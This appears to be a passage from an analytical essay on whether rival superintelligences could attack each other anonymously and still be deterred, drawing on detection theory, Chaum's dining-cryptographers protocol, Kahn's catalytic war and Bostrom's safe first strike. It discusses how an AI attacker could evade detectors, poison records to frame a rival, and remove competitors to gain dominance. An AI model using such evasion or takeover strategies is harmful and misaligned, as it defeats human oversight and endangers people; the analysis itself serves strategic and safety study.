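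| Evidence | If A did it | If B did it | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace X | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Trace Y | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| No trace | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The investigator's best strategy is to blame the suspect whose guilt would make the evidence more likely. This fails whenever the other suspect is guilty. The last column adds up to 90%, and each suspect is guilty half the time, so the investigator is wrong in 45% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

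Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the general rule for programs that try to tell AI-written text from human writing:

lowest possible error rate = (1 − TV) / 2.

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It equals 1 minus the total of the last column, or 0.1 here. At TV = 1, no piece of evidence could come from both suspects, so the investigator can always identify the right one. At TV = 0, both suspects would leave the same evidence with the same probabilities, so the investigator can rely only on the prior.

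A superintelligence might reach this limit where human investigators fall short, but it cannot do better, because the formula already assumes an investigator who knows all the probabilities and uses them perfectly. Statisticians associate the result with Lucien Le Cam, and *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (Balakrishnan and Tong, 2020) uses it to find limits on the accuracy of any estimation method.

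Unequal priors can make weak evidence useless. If A is behind 90% of attacks, no evidence in the table is strong enough to change the verdict, so the investigator does best by always blaming A. It is then wrong only 10% of the time, but it never catches B.

Schnell also shows that the posterior can reach 100% only if the evidence would have been impossible under the other explanation. If a rival can imitate almost anything, very little evidence will meet that standard.

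### What the limit means for deterrence

A high error rate does not by itself defeat deterrence, which depends on r1 − r0, the amount by which attacking raises a suspect's chance of punishment. However the victim decides when to punish, r1 − r0 cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the distribution of evidence if the suspect attacked and the distribution if it did not. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same inequality to text detectors, whose rate of correct alarms can exceed their rate of false alarms by at most the TV between the distributions of AI-generated and human-written text.

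If an attacker gains G = 30 from attacking and loses L = 100 from retaliation, deterrence needs a TV above 0.3. If L is 3,000, a TV slightly above 0.01 could be enough in principle.

Whether it is enough in practice depends on how the difference between the suspects is distributed across the possible evidence. In the table above, no evidence makes either suspect more than 60% likely to be guilty, so a victim that must be 75% sure before retaliating never retaliates. If A instead leaves an unmistakable clue in 10% of its attacks, B never does, and nothing else distinguishes them, TV is still 0.1, but the victim is certain of A's guilt after one in ten of A's attacks. If the victim then inflicts a loss of 3,000 on A, A's expected loss per attack is 300, ten times its gain. A rare clue that proves guilt can therefore deter an attacker even when frequent, ambiguous clues would not, although the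 best investigator makes mistakes equally often in both cases.

### Getting better evidence

The limit applies to a particular body of evidence, and an investigator can look for more. Schnell contrasts a detector that reads a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can keep questioning an unseen respondent and choose each question based on the last answer.

A victim could probe its rivals before any attack by telling each of them about a different, false weakness in its defences. Suppose an attack then targets the weakness described only to rival B. If B would target it in 80% of its attacks, and any other attacker in only 4% because it would have to steal the information first, the likelihood ratio is 20. A 33% prior probability that B was responsible then rises to 91%. A superintelligent rival might recognise the trap, though, and one that had broken into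 B's systems could use it to frame B.

### How well can an attacker imitate a rival?

An attacker wants TV as close to zero as possible. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) analyses a game in which the attacker's traces naturally follow a different pattern from those of the party it imitates. The attacker can alter its traces, but only by a limited average amount. The investigator looks at how often each kind of trace occurs.

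If the attacker can alter its traces only by less than a critical amount, which Barni and Tondi call the security margin, both kinds of error shrink towards zero as traces accumulate. If it can alter them by more, the investigator cannot reliably tell the two parties apart, however many traces it collects. The margin equals the "earth mover's distance" between the patterns. If each pattern is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

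Suppose an attacker's operations tend to start five hours later in the day than its rival's but are otherwise spread in the same way. The security margin is then five hours. The attacker can match its rival if it can start its operations five hours earlier. If it can move them by only three hours on average, investigators with enough records will detect the difference.

A superintelligence could easily change its working hours or its style of writing code. Moving a factory or hiding its power use would be harder. The investigator should therefore rely most on traces that are hard to alter, and the attacker should prefer attacks that leave few of them. This probably makes cyberattacks easier to disguise than attacks that need a large physical operation.

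The attacker can also corrupt the records that show what its rival's work looks like. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017), the attacker adds fake examples to these records. The investigator knows what share of the examples is fake, but not which ones. Above a certain share, called the blinding level, the investigator can no longer reliably tell the two parties apart.

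If the attacker can corrupt only these records and cannot alter the traces of the attack itself, their equations give a blinding level of TV/(1 + TV). For two parties with a TV of 0.25, this is 20%, so 20 fakes mixed with 80 genuine examples would be enough. For parties whose traces never overlap, it is 50%, so an attacker who can fake half of the records can defeat the investigator however different the two parties are. These results hold strictly only for very long records, but they show why a superintelligence might spend years on minor attacks in a rival's style before a major one. To guard against this, victims would need old records that nobody could have altered.

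*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that AI-written text will become undetectable once models imitate human writing well enough. The mathematics is right, but models do not yet imitate it that well. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Rewriting a text with AI also only partly hid its human author. These results offer investigators only limited reassurance, because AI companies have had little reason to make their models' prose undetectable, whereas an attacker would work hard to hide its traces.

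### The dining cryptographers

At least one kind of act, sending a message, can be perfectly anonymous. Chaum (1988) proves this in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, using the example of three cryptographers at a restaurant. Either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid their bill anonymously. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, without exposing the payer if it was one of them.

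Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see, so each diner sees two coins. Each diner then announces whether the two coins match, but a diner who paid announces the opposite. If an odd number of diners say "different", one of them paid; otherwise, the NSA paid.

Suppose the coin shared by A and B lands heads, the one shared by A and C also lands heads, and the one shared by B and C lands tails. If nobody paid, A says "same" while B and C say "different". If B paid, B says "same" instead, which leaves only C saying "different". A now knows that B or C paid. If the coin A cannot see landed tails, B must have paid, and if it landed heads, C must have. The coin is fair, so A learns nothing about which one paid.

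The diners can repeat the procedure to send a message of any length, and any number of people can take part. Chaum proves that, apart from what the message itself reveals, the announcements do not change the probability that any given participant is the sender. TV between the possible senders is therefore zero, and even unlimited computing power does not help identify the sender.

The proof assumes that everybody follows the rules and that the shared coin tosses are random and stay secret. Chaum explicitly excludes theft of the tosses, which would be a serious risk if rival superintelligences had broken into each other's systems. The participants also have to exchange the tosses securely beforehand. If they instead generate long sequences from a short shared key, or agree on keys through public-key cryptography, the system is only as secure as the cryptography, which a superintelligence might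 break.

The sender also needs other people to hide among. If all the other participants work together, they can always identify the sender, so in a group of three, two are enough. The protocol also leaves observers' prior suspicions unchanged, so anyone who was the obvious suspect beforehand still is afterwards.

Rival superintelligences would have little reason to join such a network if one of them might use it to order an attack, since the innocent members would also be suspected. They might still want one for other purposes, such as anonymous warnings. Chaum suggests that if someone sends a threat, a court could order every participant to reveal its coin tosses for that message. Digital signatures on the tosses would stop the sender from shifting the blame by lying about them. But a superintelligence could destroy its records and accept the resulting suspicion.

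The protocol also hides only who sent a message. An anonymous order could set off a weapon, but somebody had to build the weapon and put it in place. Chaum's result proves that an attacker can make the order untraceable, but it doesn't show that the attacker can do the same for those earlier steps.

### Repeated attacks

If an attacker cannot reduce TV to zero, each further attack gives the investigator more evidence. Suppose a suspect has a prior of 10%, and each of several independent attacks leaves evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if this suspect did it as if another did. The likelihood ratios multiply, so each attack raises the odds that this suspect is responsible by a factor of 1.5.

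| Attacks | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 86.5% |
| 17 | 985 | 99% |

Evidence that is nearly useless after one attack can therefore become strong after ten. Chakraborty and colleagues make the same argument against pessimism about AI-text detection. One short post may not reveal whether a person or a machine runs an account, but a large collection of posts usually will. They show that the TV between a collection from one source and a collection from the other approaches 1 as independent samples accumulate, unless the sources are identical.

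The table is optimistic because it assumes that every attack adds evidence against the culprit, whereas real clues sometimes point to the wrong party. Suppose the culprit leaves a certain clue in 60% of its attacks and other suspects leave it in 40% of theirs. Finding the clue multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, and not finding it divides them by 1.5. In ten attacks, the culprit leaves the clue about six times and omits it about four times, so the combined ratio is only about 1.5², or 2.25. The prior of 10% then rises to 20% instead of 86.5%. Reaching 86.5% would take about 50 attacks rather than ten. Balakrishnan and Tong show that evidence from independent observations accumulates according to its average strength on a logarithmic scale, which counts misleading clues as well as helpful ones.

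The number of attacks the investigator needs rises steeply as the attacker improves its disguise. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, it grows roughly with 1/TV². With two equally likely suspects and the 60% and 40% clue, TV is 0.2, and the investigator needs about 65 attacks to cut its error rate to 5%. If the attacker narrows the percentages to 55% and 45%, TV is 0.1 and the investigator needs about 270.

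Repetition also helps only if the attacks are independent and have the same author. If the attacker used one tool ten times, the tool's style may count as only one clue, and the posterior stays at 14%. A victim may also have to work out which attacks share an author, whereas the posts given to a text detector are already known to come from one account.

Repeated attacks can even lead investigators to blame the wrong party. If the attacker imitates B well enough that the evidence from each attack favours B's guilt by a factor of 1.5, ten attacks make B look 86.5% likely to be guilty. But the attacker has to sustain the imitation every time. If the disguise has a 3% chance of visibly failing in each attack, the chance of at least one failure in ten attacks is 26%.

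The most dangerous attack may happen only once, but a large operation can have many separate stages, such as buying materials, testing the weapon and delivering it, and evidence from each stage can accumulate in the same way.

### Equal and unequal rivals

We can compare rivals of different abilities using a hypothetical attack with 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of exposing the attacker. The chances per step are invented.

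| | Chance of exposure per step | Chance over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 3% | 46% |
| Stronger attacker | 0.3% | 6% |
| Stronger investigator | 10% | 88% |

If the victim always retaliates against an exposed attacker and never punishes the innocent, an attacker with G = 30 and L = 100 holds back in the first and third cases but attacks in the second.

At the same 3% chance of exposure per step, an attack with only three steps would expose its author just 9% of the time. Equal rivals could therefore probably deter large physical operations, which take more steps, better than brief digital ones. The attacker would also use its rehearsals to reject plans that seemed risky, so most of the attacks that took place would be hard to trace, and a victim could fail to solve any of them even if it had deterred many others.

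A stronger attacker can foresee more of the victim's methods and may use techniques that the victim does not even recognise as an attack. But its superiority can also expose it, because if only one party could have carried out an attack, that party is the only suspect. To stay hidden, a superintelligence known to be ahead would have to limit itself to attacks its rivals could also carry out, and so give up part of its advantage. One that had kept its lead secret would not face this limit. An attacker's lead might also be temporary, and a rival that caught up could re-examine the old evidence.

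When the investigator is stronger, the attacker cannot properly rehearse against a copy of itself, because the copy would miss clues that the victim would find. The attacker would therefore not know its risk of exposure, which might deter a cautious attacker but not a reckless one. A weaker attacker could still protect its communications with methods like Chaum's protocol, which works against a far more capable opponent because no amount of intelligence can predict a secret, fair coin toss. But it would also have to hide its physical preparations.

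### Would anyone believe the accusation?

A superintelligence that had correctly identified its attacker might still fail to convince others, because everyone would know it could fabricate the evidence. Suppose outside observers think there is a 33% chance that A is guilty. Suppose also that the victim would publish convincing-looking evidence 80% of the time if A were guilty and 40% of the time if A were innocent, because it would like to see A punished either way. Its accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability of A's guilt only to 50%. If the victim would accuse an innocent A only 5% of the time, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 89%.

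Better evidence does not change this calculation, since a forgery would look just as good. Observers have to judge the accuser's motives instead, so a victim that would gain from a rival's destruction is a poor witness against it, even when it is telling the truth.

A victim could make a stronger case with evidence that it could not have forged. In Chaum's system, participants who together trace a message can convince outsiders by revealing the sender's digital signatures. Chaum thought this could be unfair to the sender and described a way to prevent it, but such signatures would help a victim prove its case. Outsiders would trust them only if they believed that the victim could neither break the cryptography nor steal the sender's key.

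A victim could also commit to its records before it needed them by publishing a short code each day, computed from its sensor data but not revealing them. If it later released the data, anyone could use the code to check that the victim had not altered them since. Chaum proposes a similar commitment to stop participants from changing their announcements after hearing the others. The code would not show whether the sensors had recorded the truth, and a victim planning to frame a rival could prepare false data in advance.

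Independent witnesses would help with that problem. Suppose three other superintelligences collect their own evidence, and each would support a false accusation 30% of the time. If they decide independently, all three would support it less than 3% of the time. But if they all wanted the same rival gone, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. The most persuasive witness would be one that stood to lose from the punishment.

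A superintelligence that serves a state has to convince its own government of who attacked before the state will retaliate. The officials who decide may be unable to follow its reasoning, and they may worry that it wants a war for its own reasons. They could ask another AI to check the finding, but a copy of the first would probably share its mistakes and motives. If officials refuse to act without proof they can understand, deterrence depends on what people can verify, which may be far less than what the superintelligence knows.

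## What can an attacker gain while staying hidden?

An attacker that left no usable evidence could still reveal itself by how it used its success. The value of hiding well therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

### Aims that expose the attacker

Coercion means using harm, or the threat of it, to make somebody do something, so the victim has to learn what the attacker wants. The demand often reveals who made it. If a rival's data centres keep failing and it receives a message that the failures will continue until it gives up a disputed island, the other claimant is the obvious suspect.

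An attacker can stay hidden more easily if it demands something that anyone might want. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), mentions anonymous hackers who extorted money by cutting off cities' ability to provide vital services. A superintelligence could likewise demand money or computing power, though it would have to collect either without being traced.

A hidden attacker also gains no reputation. Bostrom notes that a state might profit from a nuclear attack because showing that it was willing to use such weapons would make it easier to coerce others. The attack would not have this effect if nobody knew which state was responsible.

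An attacker that conquers territory or resources exposes itself when it takes possession of them. It can get around this by secretly creating the pretext for a war and then fighting the war openly. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1962) describes a large power that arranges for a small power to fire a nuclear missile, or fakes the launch. The large power then disarms the small one by force, and many onlookers applaud. Investigators of a minor attack should therefore count the apparent victim among the suspects.

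The remaining aims need no admission at all.

| Aim | Does success require exposure? | What might still give the attacker away |
|---|---|---|
| Extorting money | No | Collecting the payment |
| Forcing a change of policy | Usually | The demand |
| Seizing land or hardware | Yes, unless there is a pretext | Taking possession |
| Weakening a rival | No | Who gains |
| Removing a rival | No | Who gains, among fewer parties |
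| Setting two rivals against each other | No, and exposure would ruin it | The planted evidence, and who gains |

For superintelligences, the aims in the last three rows are probably also the most valuable. Money matters less to a party that could lose everything to a competitor, and weakening a competitor is useful even if the competitor never learns what happened. The attacker may not have to hide for long either. If removing one rival makes the attacker stronger than all the others combined, it can then stop hiding.

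### Who benefits?

When an attack comes with no demand, investigators can narrow the list of suspects by asking who gained from it. Suppose there are three equally likely suspects, A, B and C. Investigators judge that B would have chosen this target 60% of the time, because it gains most from the victim's fall, while A would have chosen it 20% of the time and C 10%. The probability that B was responsible is then 67%, compared with 22% for A and 11% for C.

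But A can make the same calculation beforehand. If A picks its targets so that B will look guilty, A is as likely as B to choose this target, and the posterior for each becomes 46%. An investigator who overlooks this possibility will still blame B. Kahn warned in 1962 that a third power might run less risk by attacking if one nation was the obvious suspect. An attacker can also damage itself slightly to look like another victim.

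Inferring the attacker from who benefits still limits what it can gain, because it has to pass up the targets whose loss would help it most. Suppose A would gain 60 from an attack for which it would be the obvious suspect, with a 65% chance of punishment, and 25 from an attack that helps B more, with a 10% chance. If A would lose 100 when punished and faces no punishment if it doesn't attack, the first attack has an expected loss of 5 and the second an expected gain of 15. Suspicion therefore leads A to choose a different victim but doesn't deter it from attacking.

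How much can be learned from asking who gained also depends on the number of rivals. If there are two superintelligences and one collapses, only the other gains, and it can blame only an accident or some unknown party. If there are six and the strongest collapses, all five others gain. Each would have preferred another to take the risk of attacking, so the benefit alone hardly distinguishes them.

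Investigators also see who gained from a disaster, but they need to know who expected to gain, because a party can profit from one it didn't foresee.

### Catalytic war

A party may gain more by setting two rivals against each other than by attacking either one, because the rivals then destroy each other. Kahn (1960) called a war that a third party deliberately starts between two major powers a catalytic war. In the usual version, an ambitious country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places.

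Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could begin, roughly from most to least probable, and put catalytic war last, after accident, games of chicken, calculation and escalation. He doubted the ambitious version partly because the country that triggered the war would run an enormous risk. More important, he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build forces that reacted slowly, "with a lot of stops in them" before a decision for all-out war was reached.

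Kahn worried more about a desperate country that saw a larger war as its only way out. India, losing a war to China, might try by any available means to provoke an American strike on China and Russia. Such a catalyst need not hide its role, and attribution matters only when the catalyst works by deception. In another of his examples, China tells the Russians that it will strike the United States the next day and that they might as well join in, because the Americans will hit them anyway.

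Two years later, Kahn considered a world in which many countries had nuclear weapons, and took anonymous attacks more seriously. He wrote that if missiles from submarines destroyed two of a nation's cities, it would presumably be impossible to tell which of several countries had fired them. Suitcase bombs might let even private groups start a war between two nations.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why forces that can respond slowly are safer. He argues that people's decisions cause wars, not accidents or mischief, and that people decide badly when they might lose their ability to fight by waiting. A country whose missiles could all be destroyed on the ground has only minutes to choose between starting a war by mistake and losing its means of retaliation. If its missiles would survive, it can take the time to check where the attack came from.

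The rival also benefits. If it knows the victim can safely wait, it has less reason to fear a hasty reprisal, and so less reason to strike first. This matters especially for a rival that somebody has framed. Kahn imagines an American submarine accidentally firing missiles at the United States. The Soviets would know that none of their own submarines was responsible, but they might not believe that the Americans would wait to find out, and might attack first. A catalyst can therefore succeed without deceiving the framed party, just by making it expect to be blamed.

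Schelling also thought that the two powers should be able to reassure each other quickly after possible mischief by a third party. They could do this by verifying that neither was preparing to attack in response, even if they didn't know what had happened.

Automatic retaliation would remove these safeguards. Kahn discusses a "Suicide Pact Machine", in which a direct attack by either side automatically leads to the destruction of both. Such a threat is attractive as a deterrent because it is hard to doubt. But if the machine responds to an explosion before its source is identified, anyone who can cause an explosion can set it off.

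The effect is large for a would-be catalyst, an attacker that tries to start a war between its two rivals. Suppose it gains 200 if they go to war, and otherwise has a 30% chance of being found out and losing 100. If the war destroys both rivals, nobody is left to punish it.

| | Chance of war | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim retaliates at once | 80% | 160 | 6 | +154 |
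| The victim investigates first | 5% | 10 | 28.5 | −18.5 |

The catalyst's plan goes from excellent to bad when the victim has time to investigate, even though the chance of exposing a failed plot is only 30% in both rows. The catalyst's expected loss is also much smaller when the victim is hasty, because a successful deception destroys the parties that would have punished the catalyst.

Superintelligences might be tempted to retaliate quickly because they could make decisions in seconds and would fear that a rival could cripple them just as fast. They would also investigate faster, but some evidence would still take time to emerge, because wreckage has to be recovered and infections take days to cause symptoms. In 2018, American officials' view that Russia had attacked the Olympics became public about two weeks after the attack. A system that had to respond within minutes might have had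 little evidence except the clues pointing to North Korea.

A superintelligence could give itself more time by keeping protected copies of itself, with the means to retaliate, in many places. A single data centre that held both the machine and its weapons would be the equivalent of a vulnerable missile base. People may also misjudge which danger is worse. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) summarises a passage of Kahn's work in which most people would rather have a force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack than an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war. By Schelling's reasoning, the vulnerable force also carries a risk of accidental war, because its owner cannot safely wait.

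### Secrets that both sides keep

All this assumes that attackers hide from their victims. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studied covert interventions by powerful states in foreign wars, from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq. He found that other major powers almost always detected these interventions, and that the rival that knew often helped keep them secret.

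During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American leaders knew and concealed it. If the public had learned that the two countries were killing each other's airmen, the government would have faced pressure to widen the war, which neither side wanted. According to a Lawfare review of the book, this "collusion" was mostly tacit. Each government saw that the other was staying quiet and did the same, without negotiating a cover story.

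In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson traces the practice to the First World War, when leaders learned how easily miscalculation and hawkish opinion at home could enlarge a regional war. He concludes that rivals should often refrain from exposing each other for good publicity. Secrecy also has a drawback for the intervening state. Stacie Goddard, introducing H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), observes that open intervention is likely to be more successful, so states' preference for covert methods needs explaining.

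Cormac and Aldrich's *Grey is the new black* (2018) argues that many covert operations are implausibly deniable, meaning that the sponsor is fairly obvious but doesn't admit its role. Under the usual idea of plausible deniability, outsiders can see neither the operation nor its sponsor's hand in it. Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action* summarises the paper's view that a lack of plausibility does not make covert action useless, and adds that states have historically got away with such operations.

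Better attribution may have encouraged this approach. According to *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025), sophisticated attribution has significantly improved NATO's collective response to hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with sabotage and other covert methods. Russia has countered with physical operations that others can identify but it does not acknowledge, and it exploits the ambiguity.

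An attacker can expect to gain even if the victim usually identifies it, as long as the victim rarely retaliates. If a victim identifies 95% of its attackers but retaliates against only one in ten of those, an attacker's chance of punishment is 9.5%. If the attack gains 30 and retaliation would inflict a loss of 100, the expected loss is only 9.5, so the attacker goes ahead. Identifying every attacker would raise the chance of punishment only to 10%.

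A victim that stays silent in public can still punish the attacker privately, and this deters if the attacker understands why it is suffering. American pilots shot down Soviet aircraft over Korea while their government kept quiet about the Soviet involvement. Private punishment may be easier to carry out, because neither side has to respond to an outraged public, but other potential attackers may not notice it.

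Carson's finding may not apply widely. Aircraft, weapons and advisers in a foreign war are hard to hide from another great power, and historians cannot study operations that nobody discovered. The interventions were also mostly in third countries, and a government that overlooks a few enemy pilots abroad might not overlook an attack that threatens its own survival.

The motives for silence may not carry over to superintelligences either. In Carson's account, leaders fear that their own side will push them into escalation. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, also considers audiences, but argues that states use covert action to shape the stories about security threats that matter to the people who keep their leaders in power. A superintelligence serving a government would face these pressures. One acting for itself would have no voters or generals to manage,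 so it would gain less by pretending not to know.

The victim might still have other rivals to consider. If it openly accused its attacker and then did nothing, they would learn that they could attack it safely, whereas silence would leave them unsure whether it had noticed. It might also fear that open conflict with one rival would leave it too weak to resist the rest.

If an attacker and its victim both keep an attack secret, a third rival could try to start a war between them by publishing genuine evidence of it. The aim would be to force a response from the victim's government, which had chosen to ignore the attack. This would be easier than a false flag, because the evidence would hold up under any investigation and the third rival might not have to hide its role.

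### When the victim does not survive

A victim can choose between silence and retaliation only if it survives the attack. Bostrom uses the term "safe first strike" for a situation in which technology gives the first attacker a decisive advantage. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and launches were very hard to detect. Neither superpower could then have counted on being able to retaliate. The side that struck first would have escaped relatively unharmed, so each would have had reason to strike before the other did, even if both preferred peace. He suggests that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI might someday create similar incentives.

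The strike is "safe" because it destroys the victim's ability to respond. The victim may know who is attacking, and Bostrom does not discuss attribution in this scenario. He does discuss catching perpetrators when he writes about individuals and small groups with very destructive technology, and he concludes that some would not be deterred even if they were certain to be caught.

An attacker can escape punishment by hiding or by disarming the victim, and either may be enough. An attacker that can do both doesn't have to do either as reliably. If it has an 80% chance of destroying the victim's retaliatory force, and a 70% chance of staying unidentified if that fails, the victim's chance of striking back at it is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

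Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, is more optimistic about deterrence. He asks whether an extraterrestrial civilisation would destroy another merely because it might become a threat, and argues that it would be afraid to. In his model, the attacker escapes punishment only if four things all go right:

P(unpunished) = P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness).

The first factor is the chance that the attacker has correctly identified everything it needs to destroy. The second is the chance that it hits those targets hard enough, and the third is the chance that this permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate. The fourth is the chance that no other civilisation is able and willing to retaliate against the attacker.

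| Attacker's confidence in each factor | Chance of escaping | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 99.75% | 99% | 1% |

Korhonen works out the first two rows, and the third follows from his formula. He compares these risks with what seems to deter human states. One study of the United States and Russia assumed that the ability to hit ten cities was enough to deter an attack. The ten largest American cities held about 8% of the population, so he suggests that an expected loss of between 1% and 10% of everything may be enough. An 18.5% chance of total destruction is an expected loss well above that range.

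P(identified) is the probability that the attacker finds the victim's targets. The formula has no term for the victim or a witness identifying the attacker. Korhonen mentions this problem only in passing, when he says that survivors might learn enough to deduce where the attack came from. The model in effect assumes that anyone able and willing to retaliate will know who attacked.

If survivors and witnesses identified the attacker only a fifth of the time, the 18.5% would fall to about 4%. Korhonen thinks a risk of that size may still deter an attacker, but one hoping to remove its only serious rival might accept it.

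Multiplying the four factors also treats them as independent, but an attacker that had secretly broken into its rival's systems might know where every copy was, how to reach it and whom the rival had told. If the four conditions always held or failed together, 95% confidence in each would leave a 5% chance of punishment instead of 18.5%.

Much of Korhonen's case depends on distance. He estimates that even if the galaxy held a million civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart on average, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its forces arrived. By contrast, superintelligences on Earth could watch each other almost continuously.

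His point about survivors, however, applies more strongly to machines. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would need about 1,400 years to become seven billion. (Korhonen says little more than 700 years, which would require 2% growth.) If a single surviving copy of a superintelligence found enough hardware to double its numbers every month, it could become a million copies in 20 months. An attacker would therefore have to destroy every copy, including any it did not know about.

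### Who would punish an attacker after the victim is gone?

If no copy of the victim survives, only another party can retaliate. Kahn doubted in 1962 that other nations would retaliate for a sudden disarming attack. He thought they would resent it but probably would not go to nuclear war over something nobody could undo. The attacker could also hold what was left of the victim hostage to deter reprisals.

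Korhonen suggests a better motive for witnesses to strike an attacker than revenge, which is to protect themselves from a civilisation that has destroyed another without provocation and might do it again. The attacker may not know how strong these witnesses are, or even that they exist. Korhonen suggests that the most likely witnesses are relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies that stayed in contact with home. For a superintelligence, the nearest equivalents might be allied systems and copies it had placed with others. An apparently weak target could also be a decoy that a stronger party set up to draw out aggressors and destroy them.

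This motive depends on attribution more than revenge does. A witness that destroys an innocent suspect has not made itself safer, because the real attacker is still there and now has one fewer rival. But the witness may feel it cannot wait, since it could be next. If one of four superintelligences disappears and the two innocent survivors suspect each other, the attacker may benefit from a war between them without doing anything more.

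The victim could instead arrange in advance for retaliation after its death. It would have to leave behind a system that can recognise an attack, identify the attacker and survive long enough to do both. The system could fire at once, before it can be destroyed, but it may then hit whichever party the attacker has framed. If it waits for better evidence, it has to survive a search by the enemy that has just destroyed its maker.

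## Can deterrence work without identifying the attacker?

A victim that cannot identify its attacker may still deter attacks. It could announce in advance whom it will blame, punish every suspect, require suspects to prove their innocence, or make attacks likely to fail or to hurt whoever launches them.

### Blame announced in advance

In October 1962, while the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack (*Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba*, Teaching American History). The Soviet Union would suffer whether the order came from a Soviet general, a Cuban officer or Fidel Castro, so it had a strong reason to keep the missiles under its own control.

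The declaration still required some attribution. The United States had to see that a missile had come from Cuba, and it knew that only the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles there. But it no longer had to establish who gave the order, which is usually the hardest part.

When North Korea announced a nuclear test in October 2006, the worry was that it might sell a bomb. President Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for the consequences of passing nuclear weapons or material to anyone else (White House, *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test*, 2006).

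Two commentators wanted something closer to Kennedy's wording. *Rethinking deterrence as the grim spectre of nuclear terrorism looms*, a column in The Irish Times that year, complained that earlier administrations had used the phrase "fully accountable" and then done nothing. It proposed that the United States treat any nuclear explosion on its own or its allies' territory as a North Korean attack. In The Washington Post's *Deterring Kim Jong-Il* (2006), Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, proposed retaliating only for bombs of North Korean origin. His policy still depends on attribution, so he wanted Kim to believe that American forensics could recognise material from North Korea's reactor.

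Suppose that a bomb sold by North Korea has a 20% chance of going off in an American city, and that there is also a 5% chance of a bomb from elsewhere going off. If the United States blames North Korea for every explosion, selling a bomb raises North Korea's risk of retaliation from 5% to 24%. If it retaliates only for bombs it can trace to North Korea, and it can trace half of them, selling raises the risk from zero to 10%. Blaming North Korea for every explosion therefore deters the sale better than forensics that can trace only half of its bombs.

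But this policy lets everyone else attack without punishment. If other suppliers took advantage of that and raised the chance of a bomb from elsewhere to 50%, selling would increase North Korea's risk of punishment only from 50% to 60%. The policy would then deter North Korea no better than the forensics, and it would not deter other suppliers at all. The Irish Times column concedes that its proposal works only while there is a single rogue nuclear state.

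A party that hopes to set off a catalytic war also learns from such a declaration what it has to fake. Suppose investigators would normally want five independent clues before blaming a suspect, and a framer has an 80% chance of faking each one. The framer succeeds in faking all five about 33% of the time. If the victim has promised to retaliate based on one specific clue, the framer succeeds 80% of the time.

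Kennedy threatened to retaliate against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a nation in the Western Hemisphere. There was little risk of a third party staging such an attack to provoke retaliation, because nobody else could get a nuclear missile into Cuba. A superintelligence could make a similar threat about a weapon that only one rival possessed. An intrusion launched from a rival's territory would be a terrible trigger for retaliation, since almost anyone could arrange one.

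### Accomplices, owners and hosts

A victim can also announce that it will punish those who help an attacker or carelessly make an attack possible. In February 2008, Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, said that the United States would threaten retaliation against states, organisations or individuals that helped terrorists to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes extending the threat to those guilty of gross negligence, though the retaliation would not always be violent. It argues that people close to a plot can often stop it, and should fear the consequences if they don't.

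A threat to punish a careless party is hard to believe when that party is powerful. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, Litwak concludes that after an attack with a bomb stolen from Russia, the United States would not plausibly retaliate in kind against a country able to destroy it. He thinks threatening Russia could even be counterproductive. The United States instead helped Russia guard its stockpile and deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear weapons. By contrast, Litwak says a deliberate sale by North Korea would warrant ending the regime. Rival superintelligences that can destroy each other would also find it hard to make threats to punish carelessness believable.

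*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) says it is uncertain whether anonymous attacks can be deterred in this way, even when the threat is aimed at weaker states. A government that expects punishment for losing a weapon also has a reason to hide the loss when a warning could still prevent an attack.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a similar proposal for AI. He argues for strict liability, under which the developer of a dangerous system pays for the harm it does even if the developer took reasonable care. The equivalent between states would be for a victim to hold a government responsible for whatever its AI agents do, even if the government claims that an AI acted alone.

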